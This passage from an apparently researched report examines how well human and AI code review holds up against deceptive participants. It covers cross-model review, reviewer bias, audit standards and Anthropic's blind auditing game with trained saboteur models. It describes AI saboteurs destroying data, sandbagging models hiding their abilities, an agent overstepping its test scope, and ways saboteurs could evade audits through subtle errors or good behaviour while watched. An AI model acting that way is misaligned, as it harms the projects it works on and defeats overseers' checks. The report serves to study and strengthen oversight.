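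It is less clear that using a second company's model improved the results. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have just been the better reviewer. A cheaper Google model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The models showed some sign of having different blind spots. Of all the problems caught by two reviews, both reviews caught 52% when they came from the same model, compared with 41% when they came from different models. However, Song kept no raw output from Claude's reviews, so the records of them are weak.

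*CyberDual* offers firmer evidence. A reviewer from a second company caught about two thirds of the faults that a Claude reviewer had missed. At that rate, if the first reviewer catches 85% of the faults, the pair would catch about 95%.

The reviewers' misses overlapped far more than independent misses would. The three reviewers missed roughly 15%, 12% and 9% of the 1,088 faults. If their misses had been independent, fewer than two faults would have got past all three, but 28 did. Two of the three reviewers were Claude models, which explains part of the overlap, and some faults are probably hard for any reviewer to catch. Multiplying miss rates together therefore greatly overestimates the safety of a panel.

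A second model can also do harm if it can edit the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 competition problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and let each rewrite the other's solutions without running them. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's from 91.4% to 82.8% because it repaired 3 programs and broke 13. Claude alone did about as well as the better of the two pairings, at half the cost. So a second model seems most useful when it is at least as good as the first, which is roughly what Song also found.

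There is a more mundane problem, which is that the second review may not really have taken place. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, ran a small pilot in which a model from another company checked 20 answers by a coding agent. It made an important point about 8 of them, according to a Claude model that judged the results. (With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.)

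The researchers' tests of their own software showed that it could count a review as complete when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material. They later found that it also accepted verdicts from reviewers that had crashed. They had not recorded which reviews this affected, so they set aside 25 observations and started again. In a deception test, a reviewer that found nothing wrong because it received only part of the change looks the same as one that believed a lie. Testers should log whether each reviewer received the whole change and finished properly, and treat any other run as invalid.

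### Critics and false consensus

A team can add a critic to challenge the reviewer's findings instead of adding another reviewer. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a team of three agents: one writes code, one reviews it, and a critic examines the review before the first agent edits the code. This team did better than a team of five on a set of programming problems.

The first version of the critic failed on SWE-PRBench, which compares AI comments with human ones. The agents agreed without enough evidence. The researchers then changed the instructions to ask explicitly for disagreement, and the new version had the best F1 score of the methods they tried. They appear to have reported the improvement on the same benchmark that exposed the problem, so a new set of pull requests would be a fairer test. The ICML conference version, *Adversarial Review*, also reports gains on SWE-bench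 Verified.

Many agents can agree on a false finding. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), AI agents searched widely used software for vulnerabilities. In OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist, including all ten assigned specifically to check it. The supposed vulnerability depended on OpenSSL responding differently to two kinds of incorrect input. A fresh agent compiled the program, ran three test cases, and found that the responses were identical. The earlier agents had all reasoned from the same false assumption about the program's behavior.

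That was a false alarm, but the agents also made the opposite mistake. In a different library, they unanimously dismissed a real vulnerability, and the finding was kept only because Agarwal overrode them. The second mistake is more worrying for code review, since it amounts to unanimously approving faulty code.

Agarwal's conclusion that unanimity shouldn't by itself raise anyone's confidence seems too strong, given that it rests on a handful of cases from one person's project. In *CyberDual*, all three reviewers missed 28 faults, while the best one alone missed about 100, so approval from all three was more reliable than approval from one. But agreement among copies of one model may be worth very little. A critic that Agarwal brought in from another company found mistakes in 3 of 19 repairs that agents from the first company had approved.

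The OpenSSL case also suggests that running the code can be more useful than another round of opinions. A test of a review pipeline could record whether any reviewer ran the changed code, then compare catch rates between reviews where someone did and reviews where no one did. Reviewers might run the code more often when a change is harder, so the comparison would need the same faults in both groups.

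### The case for ending human inspection

In *The End of Code Review*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that mandatory human review is obsolete. People review code to find defects, enforce a common style, share knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes, and he thinks agents can now do all of these more cheaply. He considers it a dead end to let agents write code while requiring people to approve it, because the review queue grows as agents improve, and tired reviewers end up approving whatever looks right and passes its tests. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working time on review.

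Monperrus is surely right about cost, since Haiku's reviews at high effort cost less than a cent each. His case for quality is weaker. He ran no experiment of his own and relies heavily on the rise in agents' success on SWE-bench, from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That benchmark measures how well agents write code, and the results of the ten models in *BOBA* suggest that a model that writes code well may not review it well. The benchmark's tests are also too easy to pass. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 changes from 39 agents that had passed them, and the stricter tests rejected 18.6% of those changes, though some of the stricter tests may demand too much.

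Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may silently approve a faulty change. He mainly proposes using several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, and merging only when they agree. *CyberDual* suggests that this would help, but much less than if the agents' mistakes were truly independent. Requiring agreement would also block more sound changes. Three reviewers that each wrongly reject 6% of sound changes would together block between 6% and 18% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If one of the three were as strict as the OpenAI models in *BOBA*, the panel would block at least 41%.

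He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must take responsibility. People would also step in when agents reported uncertainty, but this works only if agents recognize when they may be wrong. In Zietsman's aviation example, Claude was wrong in all five reviews and confidently defended the wrong values, so it would have had no reason to ask for human review.

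On present evidence, the proposal is most plausible for routine changes where good automated tests define what the code should do. It is least plausible where the author may be dishonest, because the most relevant study found that lies raised an AI overseer's approvals by about 31 points. Monperrus could reply that people are easy to fool too, and that an agent that misses half of all wrong changes is still better than a maintainer who misses more.

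## How human reviewers perform and what sways them

In two controlled experiments, developers working without help found about half of the faults that the researchers had planted. Claude Opus caught a similar share of the wrong Django changes, but the code and the faults were too different for a fair comparison between people and models. The experiments are more useful for studying how reviewers influence each other, because in both, the researchers varied whether a reviewer could see someone else's comments first. Comments are one of the main ways a dishonest reviewer can influence an honest one.

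### One comment from an earlier reviewer

On most review platforms, reviewers can see existing comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether this biases reviewers. They expected a comment about one kind of bug to make reviewers better at finding that kind and worse at finding others.

Researchers recruited 85 participants, about two thirds of them working programmers, and gave each person one of two small Java changes to review. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. The researchers showed 43 randomly chosen participants a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that correctly pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The other 42 saw no comment. They then counted how many people in each group found the two remaining bugs.

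| Change | Remaining bug | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who didn't | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Same kind as in the comment (crash on a missing value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | < 0.001 |
| First | Different kind (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.275 |
| Second | Same kind as in the comment (wrong result in an unusual case) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 0.344 |
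| Second | Different kind (crash on a missing value) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.73 |

The comment made a clear difference only for the first bug in the table. Reviewers seldom check for that bug because they assume the code that supplies the value has made sure it exists. Developers already look for mistakes like the one in the second change, which may be why a reminder added little there.

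Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers of things they would overlook and don't distract them from other bugs. The evidence for the reminder is strong, at least for this one kind of bug, but the evidence against distraction is weaker. In the first change, the share of people who found the unrelated bug was 15 percentage points lower among those who had seen the comment. With only 38 people, that gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be due to a real distraction. The researchers argue that a much larger sample would have shown a trivial effect at most, but a 15-point drop would not be trivial.

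The participants were also unreliable judges of what had influenced them. In the second change, half of those who saw the comment and then found the matching bug said it had influenced them extremely, even though the comment made no significant difference to how many people found that bug. Asking reviewers after a test whether a colleague swayed them is therefore a poor substitute for a comparison arm. The researchers recorded review time only to adjust for it in their analysis, and did not ask people how confident they were in their reviews.

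### A complete review as a starting point

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues gave people a whole review to start from. The 29 practitioners, with a median of ten years' programming experience, did 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in 12 programs. Fewer than a third were mistakes in what the program did, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program.

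In a third of the reviews, the developer started without an existing review. In another third, the developer received a review written by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the last third, the developer received a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told participants that a tool had produced it.

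| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

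ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. If these reviews had not affected how the developers read the code, the developers might have found about half of the remaining issues too, for a total of around 71%. Their actual total was 50%. The 71% is a rough estimate, because the issues ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. The gap fits the researchers' finding that developers who received a review mostly commented on the places already mentioned in it.

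The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average, and their final reviews were much longer than those written from scratch. Much of the extra material was minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for other issues that people found on their own, and 1.6 for ChatGPT's other points.

Reviews that started from someone else's work took longer on average, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Confidence did not differ significantly either. Developers who had a list of every planted issue were hardly more confident than those who had found half of the issues on their own, so testers can't use a reviewer's confidence to judge how much the review has missed.

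Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers an AI review only after they have written their own, so that honest AI reviews don't bias them. This should also limit the influence of a dishonest AI review.

### From honest comments to dishonest ones

Neither experiment used a deceptive agent. The comment in the first was true, and the review in the second was accurate, although the researchers misled some participants about who had written it. No one in either experiment knowingly approved a faulty change or dismissed a correct objection, so the results don't measure how often people fall for a lie.

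They do suggest that a test should record which lines people comment on, with and without the dishonest participant. If an earlier review draws people towards certain lines, a dishonest reviewer might lower the catch rate without making a false statement. Comparing the lines could reveal this, but a test that checks only whether the honest reviewers believed a false claim would miss it.

The order of comments may matter too. One accurate comment made people about five times as likely to find a bug they would normally overlook. An honest reviewer who comments early could therefore protect the others, and a dishonest one might do more harm by commenting first than last. If testers let the order vary without recording it, they could mistake its effect for a difference between reviewers.

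The results for the complete reviews are harder to interpret. The developers kept nearly everything in them, but everything in them was correct, so careful checking and blind trust would have led to the same result. However, they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who started without a review, which suggests they did some checking.

A reviewer's history with the author may also influence the review. Spadini and colleagues describe an earlier study of tens of thousands of patches from two open-source projects, which found a strong association between how often a reviewer had worked with an author and how likely the reviewer was to vote for the patch. Another explanation for this association is that people who often work together may write better patches for each other's projects. Neither of the two experiments gave participants any history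 with the author.

### Rare targets

The earlier calculation of how many flags would be correct in a real project assumed that the catch rate stays the same when faults become rare, which may not be true of human reviewers.

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have found the same pattern with road hazards and medical images.

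Wolfe and colleagues also had newly trained airport screeners examine X-rays of five sets of bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

If code reviewers behave in the same way, a test in which half the changes are faulty will measure them when they are most vigilant. By Wolfe's first set of figures, a team that caught 93% of faults in the test would catch only 70% when faults were rare.

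The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a brief period of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also raised false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit by scattering the extra targets throughout the task. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and afterwards showed the students where it was. False alarms remained very rare.

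In the next experiment, students had to look for either a T or an O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing most often, which may explain this result. They did not examine more of each display.

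A code-review test that repeatedly plants one kind of fault might likewise raise the catch rate for that kind without making reviewers more alert to others. The comment in Spadini and colleagues' experiment also helped only with a bug like the one it described. Varying the faults would reduce this problem, though reviewers would still learn that faults were common.

The analogy with code has limits. People searching for a letter respond within seconds, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that they sometimes miss rare targets because they get used to answering "absent" too quickly. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment spent most of an hour on each review and could run the program. In a real project, they could also have questioned the code's author.

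Code reviewers also find problems often, and the developers reported nearly eight issues per review without any help. Only malicious changes are rare, and they have no standard form that a reviewer could learn to look for. Frequent honest mistakes may keep reviewers alert to malicious changes, although the experiment with two letters gives some reason to doubt this. A test full of planted faults therefore probably makes human reviewers look more vigilant than they are, but the visual-search figures can't be used to correct the score.

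### False weapons on airport scanners

Airports deliberately make screeners see threats more often. Many countries require threat image projection, a system that adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was false. The false threats keep screeners in practice and let employers score each screener.

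*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the false threats. They may catch fewer real ones, partly because some false threats look fake. When 51 of the airport's screeners rated 600 false-threat images, they judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and that 26% showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images.

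When the system put the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a problem, compared with 8% when it put the threat in a bag. Testers who plant faults in code could check whether one way of producing faults makes them recognizable as planted much more often than another.

Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images look realistic. That seems reasonable if the purpose is to keep people alert. The score is less trustworthy, because screeners may learn to look for flaws in the projection instead of for weapons. They have a good reason to learn this, since under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. A company that judged its developers by the share of planted faults they caught would give them a similar reason to study the testers' habits.

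Airports can test screeners more safely than software testers can test reviewers, because the false weapon exists only on the screen and nothing dangerous boards the plane if the screener misses it. A planted fault is real code, so the testers have to make sure they remove it.

### Testing reviewers and training them

Threat image projection trains screeners while it measures them, so a rising score is hard to interpret. The screeners may be getting better at finding weapons or only at finding projected images. Withholding feedback during a code-review test may not fully solve this problem, because Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests that the extra targets help by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone. Reviewers who notice several planted faults may therefore become more careful before anyone tells them how they did.

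A test also won't necessarily improve the people who take it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Some of the employees who fell for an email received training on the spot, while a control group received none. The trained employees did better on later emails by less than two percentage points. Most people spent very little time on the training material.

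The simulated emails were still informative as a test. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their email password, while about 31% clicked one about a supposed change in holiday policy. An employer who sent the first email one year and the second the next might conclude that staff had become far more careless, when only the email had changed. Code-review tests have the same weakness if testers change the faults or the lies between rounds.

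To find out whether a test has trained its reviewers, a team needs a second group that took the same test without the training, and new faults for both groups. Testers owe reviewers a debriefing, but giving one doesn't show that anyone learned from it. Training may also not be the best use of planted faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases among the real ones did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. For a software team, the equivalent of the second screener would be a second independent reviewer.

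### Who pays for the reviewers' time

An unaided review took 42 minutes in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, a test with 60 faulty and 60 sound changes would take 84 hours of reviewing. If only one in every 50 changes were faulty, the same 60 faults would require 3,000 reviews and 2,100 hours. Airports avoid this extra reviewing by adding false threats to bags that screeners have to inspect anyway. With a company's authorisation, testers can similarly plant faults among its ordinary pull requests. This would add about 42 hours of review for the 60 faulty changes, plus any time reviewers spend arguing with a deceptive author.

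Reviewers have little time to spare. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter described low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

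Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change looks finished but its author hasn't explained it, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. One respondent objected to changes that save the author ten minutes and take the reviewer an hour. A participant who submits a deceptive pull request creates this kind of work on purpose, and the honest reviewer gets no useful code in return.

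The survey also asked what affects reviewers' willingness to accept a change. For a change described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour, and which had passed its automated tests, 52.3% said they would probably accept it from a human author without further explanation, but only 19.7% would do so if an AI had written it. For documentation changes, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. Rahman and colleagues warn that these gaps may exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

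If reviewers act as they say they do, a test that openly uses an AI author could make them look stricter than they would be with a person who told the same lie. To learn how reviewers treat human authors, testers would have to present the AI as human, and reviewers should agree to this in advance. Testers should disclose that the author is an AI if the test is about AI authors.

When judging AI-assisted changes from newcomers, 82.4% of survey respondents rated a professional response to feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2% gave that rating to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me". Only 23.4% rated an active GitHub profile that highly. The survey recorded only what reviewers believe persuades them, so their actual decisions may differ. Politeness and evidence of testing are sensible things to look for in an honest contributor, but a deceptive agent can also reply politely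 and describe tests it never ran.

Test material could also put future contributors at a disadvantage. Respondents said they give patient, detailed feedback when they can see that a newcomer has made an effort, and switch to brief checks when they suspect unedited AI output. If maintainers discover that several promising newcomers were simulated, they may be less patient with the next real one.

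## What such a test adds to red teaming and auditing

A code-review test takes reviewers' time and some of their goodwill, so whoever commissions one should know beforehand how they will use the result. A red team can report a weakness after one successful deception, but an auditor needs much more than one failed attempt before telling outsiders that they can rely on the review.

### Finding a weakness and judging a control

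A red team that gets a faulty change into the library's booking program has shown that the review has a weakness, whether or not its method was typical. If the team fails, it has shown only that it couldn't find a way to do this in the time it had.

An auditor starts from a criterion, such as "no change goes live without approval from someone who didn't write it", and judges whether the library met it all year. The auditor can't stop at the first interesting finding, because the conclusion must cover everything in the agreed scope.

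| | Red team | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find a way past the defences | Judge whether controls (the checks meant to prevent harm) meet stated criteria |
| Independence | Helpful, but a company's own staff can do useful work | Essential, because outsiders rely on the conclusion |
| Coverage | The most promising lines of attack | The whole agreed scope, usually over a period |
| Conclusion | "This attack worked" or "we didn't succeed in the time we had" | Whether the controls met the criteria, and how confident the auditor is |

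Red-team findings can lead to quick repairs. In 2026, METR tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended the system's coverage.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures how a system or organisation behaves. An audit can include both. In these terms, a code-review test with a deceptive participant is an evaluation. It can become audit evidence once an independent person has checked that the testers did what they reported and has compared the result with a criterion.

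### How the EU tests its banks

The European Union has detailed rules for tests that deceive a company's own staff. Authorities select banks and other financial firms whose failure would do the most damage. These firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years under *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). Testers imitate attackers the firm might really face and attack its live systems.

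The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out who may know about the test. A small control team inside the firm manages it, and the firm's management and a public authority also know. The blue team, which defends the firm's systems, does not know about it. Unlike the Minnesota patches, the test has the approval of the people responsible for the staff it deceives.

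Before the attack, an outside company studies who might target the firm and how. The head of the control team then picks at least three scenarios, at most one of which may be based on an imagined future threat. The authority approves the plan, and the attack lasts at least 12 weeks. A code-review test could similarly model its dishonest participant on a documented case such as xz Utils, instead of just telling an AI agent to be deceptive.

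If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the later stages of the attack. The testers must list every leg-up in their report. A code-review test that gives the simulated participant a reviewer's permissions on the first day includes a very large leg-up, since the xz Utils account had to earn its permissions. This is a reasonable way to save time, but the test then shows what a dishonest insider could do and doesn't measure how hard it is to become one.

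The testers may not attack systems outside the agreed scope without permission. One of AISI's agents overstepped this limit when it approached a real maintainer. The control team can suspend the test if it threatens data or important services.

Once the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and the blue team go through the attack again together and look at things the testers didn't have the chance to try. The firm then writes a plan that gives the cause of each problem, the proposed fix, who is responsible for it and the risk of doing nothing.

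A firm may use its own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but it must hire outside testers for every third test. The firm chooses and pays those outside testers, so much of the independence comes from the authority, which assigns its own test managers and takes part in every phase.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation. The regulation lists what it must contain, including the dates, the business functions the test covered, the length of the attack, whether the firm used its own testers, and the documents the authority examined. The list doesn't include whether the attack succeeded, so banks with opposite results could receive attestations with the same required contents.

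Letting banks keep the attestation even if they do badly makes sense for a programme whose stated purpose is learning, since banks might resist difficult tests if they could lose it by failing. But when a bank says "we have passed through a threat-led test", that is evidence of its diligence, not of the strength of its defences. Similarly, if a software company announced that it had tested its code review against deceptive AI agents but didn't give the result, nobody could tell how well the review worked.

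### What financial auditors do about fraud

Financial auditors have long had to consider that the people who supply their evidence may be lying. The main international standard on this is ISA 240. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has just revised it, after several corporate collapses drew attention to auditors' work on fraud. The new version applies to audits of accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025).

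*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), classifies a false figure in a company's accounts as an error if the act behind it was unintentional and as fraud if it was intentional. Auditors must seek "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no significant false figures of either kind. The standard acknowledges that even a well-run audit will miss some fraud.

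The standard also warns auditors that a procedure that works well for finding errors may not work for fraud. An auditor would be making this mistake if they used the catch rates from the honest Django study as evidence that a review could stop a dishonest author.

Fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can often alter the records or override the controls. The owners and administrators of a software project are in the same position. A simulated contributor with only ordinary permissions doesn't test what they can do, so the auditor would have to look separately at the administrators' merges and at any changes to the project's settings.

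Several of the standard's requirements would improve a code-review test as well:

- Auditors must vary what they check, when they check it and how much they check, so that nobody can prepare for it. A test that arrives every March with the same kind of fault would measure the reviewers' preparation.
- They must not design their procedures to favour evidence that supports what management has told them. A company that describes its AI reviewer as strong on security shouldn't be the one to decide that all the planted faults will be security flaws.
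- Before they finish, they must step back and ask whether they have enough evidence and whether their original view of the risks still holds.
- If they find fraud, they must reconsider the evidence they already had, especially if several people may have worked together. An auditor who discovered a real dishonest reviewer would have to doubt every earlier approval from that account.

ISA 240 applies to financial accounts, so nobody has to follow it when auditing code review. Unlike a financial audit, which looks for real fraud in existing records, a code-review test introduces a deception of its own. If the test takes place in a live project, its pull requests and approvals end up in the records that an auditor later samples. The testers should give the auditor a list of them, or the auditor might count a planted approval as a real failure.

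### How much deception an AI audit can rule out

Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the American non-profit he co-founded wants to make outside audits effective and universal for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In AVERI's framework, he and more than 40 co-authors propose four levels of assurance. Higher levels require more access and money, and let auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

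| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What an audit can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment |
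| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception, for example by several parties together |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level immediately achievable. They expected the second by mid-2026 and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

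This table covers deception by the company that the auditors are examining. A code-review test simulates deception by a participant in that company's review, and a good result against one kind of deception doesn't help with the other. The library's reviewers might catch every lie from a simulated contributor while its managers hide the three earlier rounds in which the reviewers failed. An auditor who relies on the managers' word, as at the first level, has no protection against this.

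Brundage and colleagues also describe how an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Two of their examples could apply to code review. A company might submit its best-run project for testing while other projects merge changes with hardly any review. Or it might change the system after the audit, perhaps without realising that the change matters. For example, the results of an October test of Copilot might no longer apply after GitHub's November changes.

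Brundage and colleagues propose that every conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change. For a code-review test, these would include the reviewer's model version and effort setting, the approval rules, and who may override them. It is hard to decide which changes should require a new test. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on this for AI systems, and with monthly updates, a strict rule could make results expire too soon to be useful.

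They insist that auditors be independent. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, their pay shouldn't depend on the result, and a company's internal audit department doesn't count as independent. They also recommend moving away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, which has caused recurring problems in other industries. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, is more cautious and says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. The two positions are compatible for a code-review test, because the company needs frequent tests of its own to find and fix problems, and occasional outside ones if it wants other people to believe the results.

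### Anthropic's blind auditing game

Testers can also plant deceptive participants to find out how good the auditors are. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. The company audits each new Claude model before release, and also uses Claude to write research code and monitor other AI agents. A malicious model could therefore harm the company through its everyday work, and the researchers tested whether the audit would detect such a model.

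They began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew a lot about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three saboteurs from it, using examples of a model damaging Anthropic's projects. One saboteur was trained on examples of blatant sabotage. The other two were trained on examples of mostly subtler sabotage, and one of these also learned from invented documents that gave it a motive. The two benign models were the starting version itself and a model that had received further training on documents about how Claude should behave.

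Before the audit, the researchers checked that the training had worked. On Anthropic's own coding tasks, all three saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, such as destroying data, and the benign models never did. The audit was still a fair challenge, because the saboteurs behaved much like the benign models on most other tasks, and an auditor who tried only unrelated tasks would have seen little difference between the five.

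In the audit, an automated agent named Petri first put the models through invented situations, with the same settings that Anthropic uses for real audits. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, scored each transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour, and wrote summaries. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and did not know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to identify them.

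Bowman identified all five correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic, and each benign model a less than 50% chance. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, or 1 in 10 if they knew there were three saboteurs. Luck is an unlikely explanation, especially since Bowman could point to clear examples of sabotage by each of the three. But this was one game with one auditor, so it can't show how often other auditors would succeed.

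The automated agent did much worse without him. Its overall report and average scores exposed only the saboteur that had learned from blatant examples. The agent nearly always flagged the other two saboteurs' work in its summaries of individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a few averages.

In an invented example, auditors score 1,000 transcripts from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means open sabotage. The benign model is often erratic and averages 3.00. The saboteur behaves the same way in 990 transcripts but scores 10 in the other ten, which raises its average to 3.07. A difference of 0.07 would be unlikely to alarm auditors, even though it comes from ten transcripts of open sabotage.

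Bowman avoided the problem by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Many of the useful ones had scored highly for bizarre behaviour, a category not obviously related to sabotage.

The task was hard partly because the benign models misbehaved more often than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released Sonnet 4.5 on their averages alone. The automated agent's poor result may therefore overstate how often it would miss a saboteur among well-behaved models. But an auditor can't assume that the next model will be well behaved apart from any sabotage.

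Averages can hide failures in code review too. A review that stops 190 of 200 faulty changes has a catch rate of 95%. But if the ten it missed were the only ten that affected the login system, it caught none of the faults in the place where an attacker might most want one. Someone should read the missed changes before anyone relies on the average.

The larger limitation is that the saboteurs were overt, and nobody had trained them to hide from an audit. They sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditors more opportunities to catch them. Some also stated their aims in private reasoning that the auditors could read. A more careful saboteur might do slightly poor work that looks like honest error. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, and the auditors would have to compare the models' performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues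 report that their automated agents don't yet make such comparisons effectively. A saboteur might also recognise the audit and behave well until it was over.

There is some evidence that auditing is much harder when a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team of auditors could not reliably distinguish models that concealed their abilities from benign ones. Anthropic's game used different models and methods, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the effect of hiding. The difference is still a strong reason not to extend Anthropic's result to saboteurs that try to avoid detection.

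Bowman was also an Anthropic employee and co-wrote the study. This is unlikely to have affected his answers, because he didn't know which models were saboteurs. But it means the company was checking its own audit, which is useful for improving the audit but is not independent evidence that it works.

### Dated evidence about a control

An auditor of the library's code review would probably begin with records. Suppose the library requires two approvals for each change, one of which can come from its AI reviewer, and the records show that every change that went live last year had both. They don't show what would have happened if an approver had been dishonest, because as far as anyone knows, none was.

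A simulated deceptive reviewer can supply that missing evidence. In a hypothetical test, an AI agent plays a deceptive reviewer who has permission to approve changes. It approves 40 faulty changes in a copy of the project and assures everyone that they are fine. The AI reviewer being tested then examines each change. It stops 34 and approves six, which go live in the copy. When it sees the same 40 changes without the dishonest review, it stops 37.

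The auditor's conclusion depends on the criterion. The control worked all 40 times if the criterion is that every change needs two approvals, but it failed six times if the criterion is that one dishonest reviewer must not be able to get a faulty change into the program. Both conclusions are correct, so a company that wanted a clean report could ask for the first criterion. A reader who saw only "the approval control operated effectively" would not know that six faulty changes went live.

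The AI reviewer missed six faults with the dishonest review and three without it. McNemar's test would give a p-value of at least 0.25 for a difference of three faults, so the auditor should be careful about attributing the extra misses to the deception, though all six are real failures whatever caused them.

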